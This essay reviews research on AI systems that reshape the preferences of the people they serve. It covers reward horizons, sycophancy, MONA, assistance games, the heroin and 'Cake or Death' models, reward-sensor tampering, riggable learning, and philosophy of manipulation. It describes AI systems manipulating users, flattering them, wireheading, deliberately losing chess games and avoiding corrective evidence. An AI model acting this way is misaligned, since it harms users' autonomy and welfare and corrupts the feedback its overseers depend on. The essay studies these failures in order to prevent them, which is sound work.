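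An uncertain scale doesn't make real-time reward safe, though, because the error can also go the other way. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the unchanged person rates doing nothing at 5 and the system's intervention at 0, while the changed person rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer that the system do nothing, so it is clear what the system should do. Yet over ten steps doing nothing scores 50, while intervening at every step except the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Intervening scores higher because it makes the person rate both options more highly.

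Another reply is that if Bob truly objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, his rating should be low enough to prevent it, but how low it must be depends on the horizon. In the bliss example, protecting the current preferences for 100 periods would take a rating of −490 or lower. And if the current person may exaggerate their ratings to protect their preferences, the reshaped person may do so too. The reshaped person could raise their rating of bliss, the current person would have to lower theirs further, and neither would have a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

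Even if designers include the person's preferences, θ, in the state and write a single reward function that depends on them, they still have to decide which version of the person supplies the rating when an action changes that person. If they use the preferences held at each step, the objective is again real-time reward.

### Short horizons as a remedy

In the bliss example, a horizon of four periods or fewer removes the influence incentive under real-time reward. Shortening the horizon is therefore an obvious remedy. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system trained over a shorter horizon never has the chance to carry them out. Other kinds are quick but reduce reward at first. Compared with an active life, reshaping the person in the bliss example loses 15 points in the first period and gains 5 in each later one, so a short horizon ends before the gains outweigh the loss.

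But a short horizon does not prevent influence that raises the score immediately, and it leaves out any harm that comes later. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as their example. Suppose an ordinary article scores 5 and a misleading headline scores 8, but the headline makes the reader trust the site less, so whatever the site shows the next day scores 1. A system with a one-day horizon picks the misleading headline.

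A system that plans two days ahead, and replans each morning, does better. Clickbait today would score 8 + 1 = 9 over the two days. An ordinary article today and clickbait tomorrow would score 5 + 8 = 13, so the system shows the article. The next morning it faces the same choice and puts off the clickbait again. YouTube tried longer horizons in its recommender system partly to avoid clickbait.

But a longer horizon may make other kinds of influence worthwhile. A recommender that has stopped using clickbait might instead build up an addiction, which takes time to develop but yields high reward afterward. Influence also doesn't always become more attractive as the horizon grows. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6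 to 15, so lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 would make influence optimal, and lengthening it further to 20 would make it suboptimal again.

Chatbots have a version of the clickbait problem. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for training language models for people's well-being, argues more broadly that labels people give within a single session favour agreement and validation even when disagreement would serve the user better.

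Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that training on immediate satisfaction overlooks what repeated use does to people's skills, relationships and confidence in their own judgment. They call the general problem "alignment myopia" and want developers to take these slower effects into account. They also warn against choosing the wrong long-term measure. Recommender systems moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users kept coming back, but the change often failed to reduce addiction or made it worse.

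Theorem 1 suggests another reason to be cautious about OpenAI's promise. If long-term satisfaction means what users report after a year, a system has a year to make them easier to satisfy, far longer than short-term ratings allow. Correcting for sycophancy this way could therefore strengthen the incentive to change users' preferences, unless the long-term measure can detect when their satisfaction results from such a change.

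It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations can make it converge on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

The bliss example shows how this could happen. Suppose a system chooses one period at a time, but picks whichever option has the higher predicted satisfaction over the next ten periods. The first version gives everyone an active life, apart from occasional trials of bliss. In the resulting data, one period of bliss followed by nine active ones scores −10 + 9 × 2 = 8, against 50 for ten active periods, so the second version still gives people with their current preferences an active life. But for people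 whom the trials have already reshaped, another period of bliss followed by nine active ones scores 28, against 20 for ten active periods, so the second version keeps them in bliss. In the second version's data, a first period of bliss therefore scores −10 + 9 × 10 = 80, which is more than 50, so the third version gives bliss to everyone.

This sequence depends on accurate predictions and enough data about people whose preferences have already been reshaped. Real recommender systems work with noisy data and changing users, and also filter their results in other ways. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how much these complications weaken the effect.

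In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a way to keep a system's horizon short without making it useless at long tasks. The system maximises only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits the incentive to the present state and the reward for the present action.

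In the bliss example, an overseer who shared the person's current preferences would see where the first period of bliss was leading and give it a low score. Later high ratings could not offset that score, because the system would not be adding them up. But this works only if the overseer judges the plan in advance. If approval depended on how satisfied the person turned out to be, the objective would again count ratings from reshaped preferences.

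Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop a system from flattering someone within a single reply, and that the system still has an incentive to win over the overseer. A MONA system may also perform worse than an ordinary one, since it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Their proof concerns the narrower instrumental control incentive, so a MONA system might still change people as a side effect of actions the overseer approves.

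### Why full knowledge does not settle the question

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system has complete information about which reward functions a person could have and how its actions would move the person from one to another. No real system has this much information, but they argue that the assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because the difficulty remains even without uncertainty about people's preferences. The system in the bliss example can predict exactly what the person wants now and what they would want after reshaping, but these predictions don't determine which of the two it should serve.

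Designers must choose which preferences the objective counts, and they have options besides real-time and final reward. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Some use a person's initial preferences, the preferences the person would have developed without the system, or a single privileged set. Another requires every version of the person to agree. Each of the eight either permits undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system may do nothing.

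The same question arises with ordinary changes of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral preferences were unstable over time and examines which of those preferences an AI system should follow. The system should follow a later answer when it is better considered than the earlier one, but perhaps should ignore other changes.

Carroll and colleagues make the point most clearly with a second story that uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, although Carroll and colleagues add that this might be paternalistic. Far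 fewer would want the other system to make Bob a conspiracy theorist. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the ratings and the effects of each action can't treat them differently. A designer who wants the system to help Diana and leave Bob alone needs further information, such as how each change comes about or whether it leaves the person better able to judge.

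## How a system that learns preferences can steer what it learns

A system that follows Russell's three principles, unlike the one in the bliss example, has to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and its own actions can affect that evidence. This is true even if it treats the preferences as a fixed fact, which would seem to remove any reason to manipulate people, since changing a person would not change the fact.

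### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) sets out the mathematics behind this plan. It models a human and a robot as players in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. The game works like a Markov decision process in which both players act, the human choosing aᴴ and the robot aᴿ. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world and the parameter θ encodes what the human wants.

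θ is chosen at random before play begins and never changes. Only the human observes it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches the human act. Because the robot receives the same reward as the human, it does best by finding out what the human wants and helping them get it. A robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, without learning to want coffee itself.

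The human also gains by teaching. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two paperclips might make 90 more, worth 46.8, while 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better by making one of each, so the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable.

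This design appears to remove the influence incentive, because nothing the system does can change θ. In the bliss example, once the system had learned the person's current preferences, it would score every period of bliss at −10, however content the person became.

The system might instead leave the person alone and look for evidence that favours an easier θ, but correct updating prevents this too. Suppose the system assigns a 70% probability to its owner preferring an active life. It can ask her a question, and it assigns a 60% probability to her saying yes. A yes would raise the 70% to 90%, and a no would lower it to 40%. The average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, so the system can expect the answer to make it better informed, but not to shift its belief in a particular direction. Stuart Armstrong proves the general result in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015).

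Assistance games have grown since 2016, from around ten possible goals or fewer in early ones to about 10⁴⁰⁰ in the environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025). The assumption that the human's preferences are fixed has loosened only a little. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is set before play begins, so the assistant can't alter it.

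They also prove that their guarantees need this restriction. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has only two signals to send, and an adversary picks each new preference after seeing all the earlier rounds. The best fixed scheme, chosen with hindsight, would have served the human correctly in at least two-thirds of rounds. The adversary can hold the human and assistant to half on average, however many rounds they play. The guarantees don't cover a person whose preferences the assistant influences. But such a person is not an adversary, so the result doesn't prove that assistance fails whenever preferences respond to the assistant.

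### The heroin model

Even when θ is fixed, people's behaviour does not directly reveal their preferences. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong points out that preferences are not simply facts about the universe. A system needs bridging assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour, such as somebody ordering Sichuan hot pot.

In Armstrong's *Heroin model*, a bad bridging assumption leads a system to change people while it regards their preferences as unchangeable. The system chooses whether to force heroin on a person, who then seeks heroin strongly or mildly, ignores it, or avoids it mildly or strongly. The person will desperately seek more if the system injects them and will mildly avoid heroin otherwise.

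The system does not know this at first. It considers simple hypotheses about what the person wants and also compound ones, in which the person wants different things depending on whether the system has injected them. Each hypothesis gives a value to each of the system's options:

| Hypothesis about the person | Force heroin | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly dislikes heroin | −1 | 1 |
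| Strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly likes it if injected, mildly dislikes it if not | 2 | 1 |

Armstrong gives the system sensible starting beliefs, with a probability of 0.45 that the person strongly dislikes heroin and 0.45 that they mildly dislike it. Even if the remaining 0.1 all went to strong liking, forcing heroin on them would be worth 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. Leaving them alone would be worth 1.15, so the system does that.

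Now suppose that before it acts, the system learns exactly how people behave, and that it assumes they are rational, meaning that they always act according to what they want. Only the last row of the table then explains why people seek heroin desperately after an injection and avoid it otherwise. Forcing heroin is worth 2 and leaving the person alone is worth 1, so the system forces heroin.

The mistake is to assume that people are rational. The heroin injection actually overwrites what the person wanted. The craving would follow whatever they had wanted before, so it is no evidence about their original preferences. But the system can't discover this by watching people more closely, because a complicated enough preference will make any behaviour look rational. As one commenter put it, the predictions are identical whether heroin replaces people's preferences or people have compound preferences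 about heroin.

The system never represents its actions as manipulation. It maximises one fixed function, but that function scores the person's life after the injection by what they want after it, so the reshaped preferences still count towards the score.

The model is a limited reply to people who trust in a system's knowledge of human values. Its system predicts behaviour perfectly but has a false belief about what people want, so a critic can fairly say that it doesn't know their values. The model does show that predicting behaviour better can make a system act worse. Another commenter suggested replacing the heroin with a single sock, after which the person goes looking for the other one. The structure is the same, yet giving someone the sock seems fine. To tell the two cases apart, as with Bob and Diana, the system would need to know more than what people do before and after the change.

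### An objection about constants

The most serious objection in the comments on *Heroin model* is that people's behaviour doesn't determine what the system will do. Subtracting 1,000 from the compound function in the last row whenever the system forces heroin gives a new function that predicts the same behaviour. This is because the person never gets to decide whether the system injects them, and lowering all their later options equally doesn't change which one is best. But under the new function, forcing heroin is worth 2 − 1,000 = −998, compared with 1 for leaving them alone. Which function the system adopts depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigned before seeing any evidence.

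Armstrong agreed that comparing utility functions requires a common scale. He had first built the model around reward signals, and the system would estimate the size of a reward from how hard people work for it afterwards. A desperate search for heroin would then be evidence of high reward after the injection. The commenter asked why the search wouldn't be evidence that going without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong called this a good point. Someone else imagined a drug that only cures its own withdrawal symptoms. Nobody would gain by starting on it, but users would work hard to get more.

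The commenter suggested checking whether people try to cause or prevent the change itself. If they try to prevent it, the system should infer that they prefer life without it. If they do neither, the system should value both outcomes equally. This would protect people from forced injections, which they try to avoid. It would protect them less from changes they don't anticipate. Someone who accepts a long series of slightly tastier meals makes no effort to prevent the result, and the system could interpret that as indifference.

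The objection therefore refutes the claim that the system must force heroin, but it doesn't show that the system is safe. If behaviour cannot reveal the constant, no amount of observation will correct a dangerous prior.

The commenter also disputed that the system makes preferences easier to satisfy, arguing that addicts might demand twice as much heroin as it could supply. Armstrong replied that heroin was only a first step towards wireheading the person. Once they were addicted, the system could offer them heroin for agreeing that some function r was their true reward function. If it still assumed that people are rational, it could take their agreement as proof, whichever r it had chosen. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail because r and r − 1,000 still look the same.

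### Avoiding and faking the evidence

A system can control what it learns without drugging anyone, as in Armstrong's simpler example, "Cake or Death". An agent gives equal probability to the views that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which view is right, and it has already worked out that the answer would be "cake".

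If the agent asks, it will value only cake, bake one, and score 1. If it does not ask, its values stay evenly split between cake and death, and causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it avoids asking. The agent can predict the answer, but its values change only when it hears the answer.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which an agent that can foresee how its values will change must change them now. The rule has to hold conditional on every fact. Otherwise the agent might still avoid a statement such as "the harder option is the right one", which favours neither cake nor death on average but always lowers the agent's reward. Armstrong admits it isn't clear how to design an agent that obeys the rule.

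Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that fakes the evidence it learns from. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. In their example, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can also set its reward sensor to report any number. The agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a false one, which scores a loss at 1. Both functions score the neutral position at 0.

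If the agent loses and makes its sensor report 1, only the false function is consistent with that report. The agent then becomes certain that this function is correct and assigns its defeat a value of 1, so it loses on purpose.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict which actions the agent may take. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the sensor will report r in state s, and let C(r | s) be the probability, given the agent's beliefs about the utility function, that s is worth r. The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r in every state the action could lead to. Losing with a reset sensor fails this test because the sensor is certain to report 1, but the probability that a loss is worth 1 is 1/3. Under the restriction, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than a neutral position's value of 0.

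In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, none of the restricted agent's permitted actions involved tampering. However, the proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and the designers have to supply beliefs for which B and C agree when nobody has tampered.

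The same test might catch some manipulation of people, if a system predicts that a plan is certain to be praised but thinks its principal probably dislikes it. But the test would not stop the heroin system once that system had learned how people behave. It would then believe that people want heroin after an injection and predict that they will seek it, so its beliefs and predictions would match.

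### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a general account of these failures. They treat a learning process ρ as a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R, given the complete history h of what the agent did and observed.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, so that the agent learns about R only by learning which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a rule η such that

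P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ and ξ is the agent's prior over them. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same under every policy. It is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change that average.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The child accepts whatever answer it gets. Banking earns 10 if the answer is "banker", and medicine earns 1 if the answer is "doctor". What the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what it believes about its parents:

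| The child's belief | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with either answer equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say "banker" and father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the world and either parent can reveal it. If they answer independently, the child can't change the odds of either answer by choosing whom to ask, but there may be no fact to discover. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain of banking if it asked her and of medicine if it asked him, so the environment alone cannot determine the right career. If the child knows how they would answer, it can choose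 the career by choosing which parent to ask.

An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that leaves it worse off under every reward function it could learn. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 it would get from asking its father. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse for both a banker and a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss. Any riggable process will lead to one after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

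Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards to earn 1 if its opponent wins. Each reward function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

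Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and a theorem in the paper gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same optimal behaviour. But the matching process may use reward functions that nobody would choose. In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, one such process gives the child, in worlds where both parents would say "banker", one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

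### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an agent that must maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what was written an hour ago, the agent cannot influence the reward. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if it refers to what somebody would have written had they never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because its own message is not evidence of what that person would have written. In general, designers choose a default policy, and the agent learns whichever reward function that policy would have led it to learn. Using the preferences that people would have had without the system is an example of this approach.

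The paper tests this on a small grid in which a simulated agent can walk to a pile of money, a stethoscope, its father or its mother. Reaching the money earns 10 if the correct career is banker, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if it is doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent gives the two careers equal weight until it asks a parent. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to ask the mother, so the career she would name counts as correct.

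| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answers independently | Asks father, who is nearer: 2.45 | Asks mother: 5.0 |
| They agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks father: 5.2 | Asks father: 5.2 |

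These figures measure each agent's success at the correct career. By its own measure, the standard agent did much better in the second case, scoring 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It avoided asking either parent because it could predict that both would say "doctor". In the first case, it could already predict that its mother would say "banker", but it walked to her anyway because the money would be worth the full 10 only if it heard her say so.

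The counterfactual agent did better because the designers had decided in advance whose answer was correct. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. Designers who want to correct a system's idea of human preferences as they go may therefore have to leave it some opportunity to influence the corrections. Even a rule such as "ask a parent" would require precise definitions of "ask" and "parent".

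### Knowledge of values and knowledge of weaknesses

The heroin system would have behaved better if it had known how people fail to act on what they want. But Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this knowledge is dangerous in itself. They distinguish people's preferences from their irrationalities, the ways they fail to pursue those preferences. Behaviour results from both, so a system cannot recover preferences from behaviour alone, but it could if it also knew the irrationalities.

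Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day out of 1,000 and earns a reward of 1 if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five relate to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video's preference features and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user finishes the video with probability

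exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and gains 10 − 100Δ_R² from watching it, where 0 is the value of doing something else. Only a close match to the user's preferences makes a video worth their time.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.6. The user would gain 5 from it but has only a 52% chance of finishing it. Another video has Δ_R² = 0.13 and Δ_p² = 0.1. The user would lose 3 by watching it but has a 79% chance of finishing it. A recommender that has this information and maximizes completed views will choose the second video.

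Gorman and Armstrong compared recommenders that started with information about the user's preferences, their irrationalities, both or neither, and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. The one with both got users to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with an average reward of about −2.4. An aligned recommender, which always chose the video that best matched the user's preferences, got them to finish about 46% but left them with an average reward of about 3.

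Knowing users' preferences and knowing their irrationalities were equally useful for getting videos watched, but they affected users differently. The recommender that began knowing only preferences did the least harm, because it had to offer people something they liked. As it learned their irrationalities from which videos they finished, it exploited those too, and users' rewards fell. The recommender that began knowing only irrationalities exploited them fully at first, then served users somewhat better as it learned what they enjoyed. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their preferences, and that designers should teach it values directly rather than have it learn biases and deduce values from behaviour.

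Part of this result follows from the simulation's design, since matching a user's weaknesses makes a completed view more likely and never benefits the user. The users' preferences are also fixed, so the recommender exploits people without changing what they want. The clearest comparison is between the aligned recommender and the one with full information. Both had the user's exact preferences, so the difference of more than five points in their users' rewards came from their different objectives.

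It may also be impractical to keep a system from learning about people's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong accept that a system learning human values will inevitably also learn about human irrationalities and behaviour. Their own recommender did so just by observing whether people watched to the end.

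## When a person's later endorsement counts

A person who has come to endorse a life of bliss will sincerely report that nothing is missing from it. How much that report should count depends on how they came to make it, and on whether a life can lack something that the person living it does not miss. We start with how a change happens, because we could not tell Bob's story from Diana's by the numbers.

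### Means of changing what people want

*Rational persuasion* gives a person reasons and works only if the person finds them good. *Coercion* changes a person's options, by force or threat, but leaves their judgment alone. *Direct alteration* acts on the brain through surgery, drugs or electrodes, so the new preference does not depend on what the person thinks of it. *Manipulation* is harder to define. Like persuasion, it works through a person's thoughts and feelings, but it bypasses their judgment.

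Researchers who study manipulation by AI systems build their definitions from four features:

- *Incentive*: the system's objective rewards changing the person.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it were pursuing that reward, whether or not it has any inner life. If an assistant compliments a user whenever she thinks of cancelling her subscription, and stops once compliments no longer change her mind, it behaves as if it intends to keep her.
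- *Covertness*: the person does not know that the system is influencing them, or does not know how.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off.

A workable definition of manipulation combines incentive, intent and covertness. Under it, a system manipulates someone if it acts as though it were deliberately and secretly pursuing a reward for changing them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the system covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user cannot see.

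Neither definition mentions harm, which helps when the manipulated person ends up blissful and endorses the result. Deciding whether the bliss harmed them requires choosing whether to judge it by their original preferences or their reshaped ones. Under either definition, a critic can show that the system manipulated the person without settling whether they are worse off.

Covertness is more doubtful as a requirement for manipulation. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* traces this requirement to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, and objects that many clear cases of manipulation are not covert. A mother who tells her son that he will break her heart by moving abroad hides nothing, and he may know what she is doing and stay anyway. Some theories therefore list several features, such as harm or damage to autonomy, and treat an influence as manipulative if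 it has enough of them. But if harm is on the list, a truthful argument that makes somebody miserable could also count as manipulative.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that we should hold AI-generated content to stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. One worry behind the proposal is that a flattering assistant may talk to millions of people, far more than a flattering friend could influence.

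### Legitimate changes of value

Another test is whether the change is *legitimate*. Political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it gained and uses power, even if its policies are poor. Similarly, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. This standard applies to the process because nobody can judge the result neutrally. The change replaces the values that the person would use to judge it.

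A change in someone's preferences can be more or less legitimate. Suppose a video site keeps recommending chess videos to a man who had no interest in chess, and after a month he plays every night. Nobody forced or deceived him, but he did not set out to love chess, and the site chose the videos to keep him watching.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson about how anyone could direct a change towards values they do not yet have. If a person's new values follow from their old ones, they have only worked out what they already cared about. If they do not, the change seems to be something that happened to the person. Callard's solution is that what a person does now can depend on values they will only have later. A novice who gets up at four to meditate may have only a dim idea of what is good about it, and does it for the sake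 of values that the practice will eventually give her.

These definitions can be tried on four people who end up wanting bliss:

| Case | Incentive | Intent to change them | Covert | Person directs the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monks who ask for it | Possible | No | No | Yes, while they can leave |
| A lawyer convinced by a sound argument | Possible | Possible | No | Yes |
| A man won over by covert flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
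| A woman whose brain the system edits without permission | Yes | Yes | Either | No |

The monks in the forum debate about Loosemore's essay wanted something like this state before the system arrived. They know what it is and ask for it, so the system doesn't need to reshape their preferences. The difficulty is that a monk who can never leave the state can't change course. That need not make the choice illegitimate, since a surgical patient can't stop an operation halfway through either, but the patient wakes up afterwards and can complain. A monk who tried the state for a week, came back, and asked for it again would have a much better claim to have directed the change.

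Suppose the lawyer's assistant shows her that ambition has made her unhappy for twenty years and that she has been happiest on quiet days at home. She checks this against her diaries, agrees, and gives up her career for a life of contented idleness. The assistant may gain from this, because she is now easier to please, but an incentive alone doesn't turn persuasion into manipulation. She was protected because she could check the argument and reject it if it was bad. That protection is weaker if the assistant could give ten sound arguments for idleness and ten for her old life, but gives only those for idleness and hides the fact that it left the others out.

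The flattered man is lonely, and his assistant praises his independence each time he turns down an invitation. After a year he wants no company but the assistant's. The compliments may all be true, but this is still manipulation, because he did not choose the direction of the change and did not know there was one. It would help to know whether he would keep his new preference if he found out what had happened. If he lost it, it had depended on concealment. But he might keep it either because he had discovered something about himself or because the assistant had changed him too deeply for finding out to matter.

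The woman's case shows that covertness cannot be the whole objection, because the operation would be no more acceptable if the system sent her a letter the day before. With that warning, the operation would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires covertness, but it would still be coercion, because the system overrides her refusal by force. The use of surgery does not settle whether the change is legitimate either, since the same operation performed on a monk at his own request would belong with the first case. The difference between surgery and argument still matters, because a surgeon with enough skill could install a love of bliss or a love of counting blades of grass equally well, while a sound argument can only lead to conclusions that it supports.

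One drawback of legitimacy as a standard is that it would forbid a system from secretly removing everybody's taste for cruelty, even though the result would be excellent. It also doesn't settle whether the flattered man is worse off, because he could be right to endorse his life even if the way he came to endorse it is a reason to distrust his judgment.

### The earlier self and the later self

Ordinary decisions raise the same problem. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* uses the example of someone deciding whether to have a child who expects that parenthood would change their values. They could decide by the values they have now or by those they will have when they live with the result.

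Carroll and colleagues ask the same question about Alice, whose assistant made her comfortable with eating badly. She endorses the result, but the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified by it. They also adapt an opposite case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and his assistant could motivate him to, but he would dislike the life of a poet. If later endorsement always settles the matter, then so does later dislike, and the assistant should let Derek's ambition lapse.

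The later self has the advantage of experience. Someone who has never felt sustained bliss may be as poor a judge of it as a childless person is of parenthood. But the reshaped person may remember that she loved her friends and her work without being able to feel why, which would make her a poor judge of her old life. The reason to favour the earlier judgment is that the system had no part in forming it, not that it came first.

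### Satisfied desires and Parfit's addict

Whether the reshaped person has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

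According to a simple desire-fulfilment theory, a person who endorses their bliss is well off, because they want bliss and have it. The best argument for such a theory is that it leaves people with authority over their own welfare, so no philosopher or machine has standing to tell a contented person that they are badly off. The theory also requires that desires actually come true, so a system can't fulfil them by deceiving people about their situation.

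In Parfit's case against it, a man offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. Every morning after that, the person will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but becomes very painful if it is not fulfilled within an hour. The man promises a lifetime's supply, so that never happens. The injections and their after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of the person's life goes on as before.

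*Summative* theories add up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength. Suppose an ordinary day's fulfilled desires are worth 20 points and the morning craving is worth 30. On this count, the addiction raises each day from 20 points to 50 and makes the person's life two and a half times as good, though hardly anyone would think the man had done them a favour.

A defender could reply that only frustrated desires count, as losses, and that fulfilling a desire is worth no more than not having it. The addict then gains nothing, which seems right. But this reply makes the bliss case worse. The woman with a hundred desires, of which a good system can fulfil eighty, now scores −20. If the system replaced them all with a single desire that it can always fulfil, she would score 0. The theory therefore gives the system a reason to remove any desires it cannot fulfil.

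Parfit prefers *global* theories, as Heathwood's (2020) commentary notes. These count only preferences about large parts of one's life or about one's life as a whole. People would rather live without the addiction, so on a global theory the daily injections do not benefit them. This resolves the case of the addict, who never wanted to become one and may still wish he hadn't. It gives less protection against a system that reshapes preferences, because the system can also change preferences about one's whole life, so that the person prefers the blissful life as a whole as well as each morning.

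*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a cleaner case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, with no craving or deception. A pill would replace his desires with others that give him a higher lifetime level of well-being. Without it, he would go on loving Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would have a very happy and satisfying life. If only total lifetime well-being matters, he should take the pill. If he hesitates, he probably thinks of Sam as someone who matters to him, not as one of many possible sources of satisfaction. On that view, his later self's greater satisfaction does not make up for the loss of his love for Sam.

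### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Some philosophers accept that preferences matter but discount those formed in certain ways. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the political theorist Jon Elster uses Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and so decides that they are sour. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that changes to fit the options a person has. Elster objects that the change happens without the fox's awareness. He contrasts it with deliberate character planning, in which a Stoic or a Buddhist trains himself to want less. The same contrast distinguishes monks who train their own desires from a man whose desires were changed by flattery.

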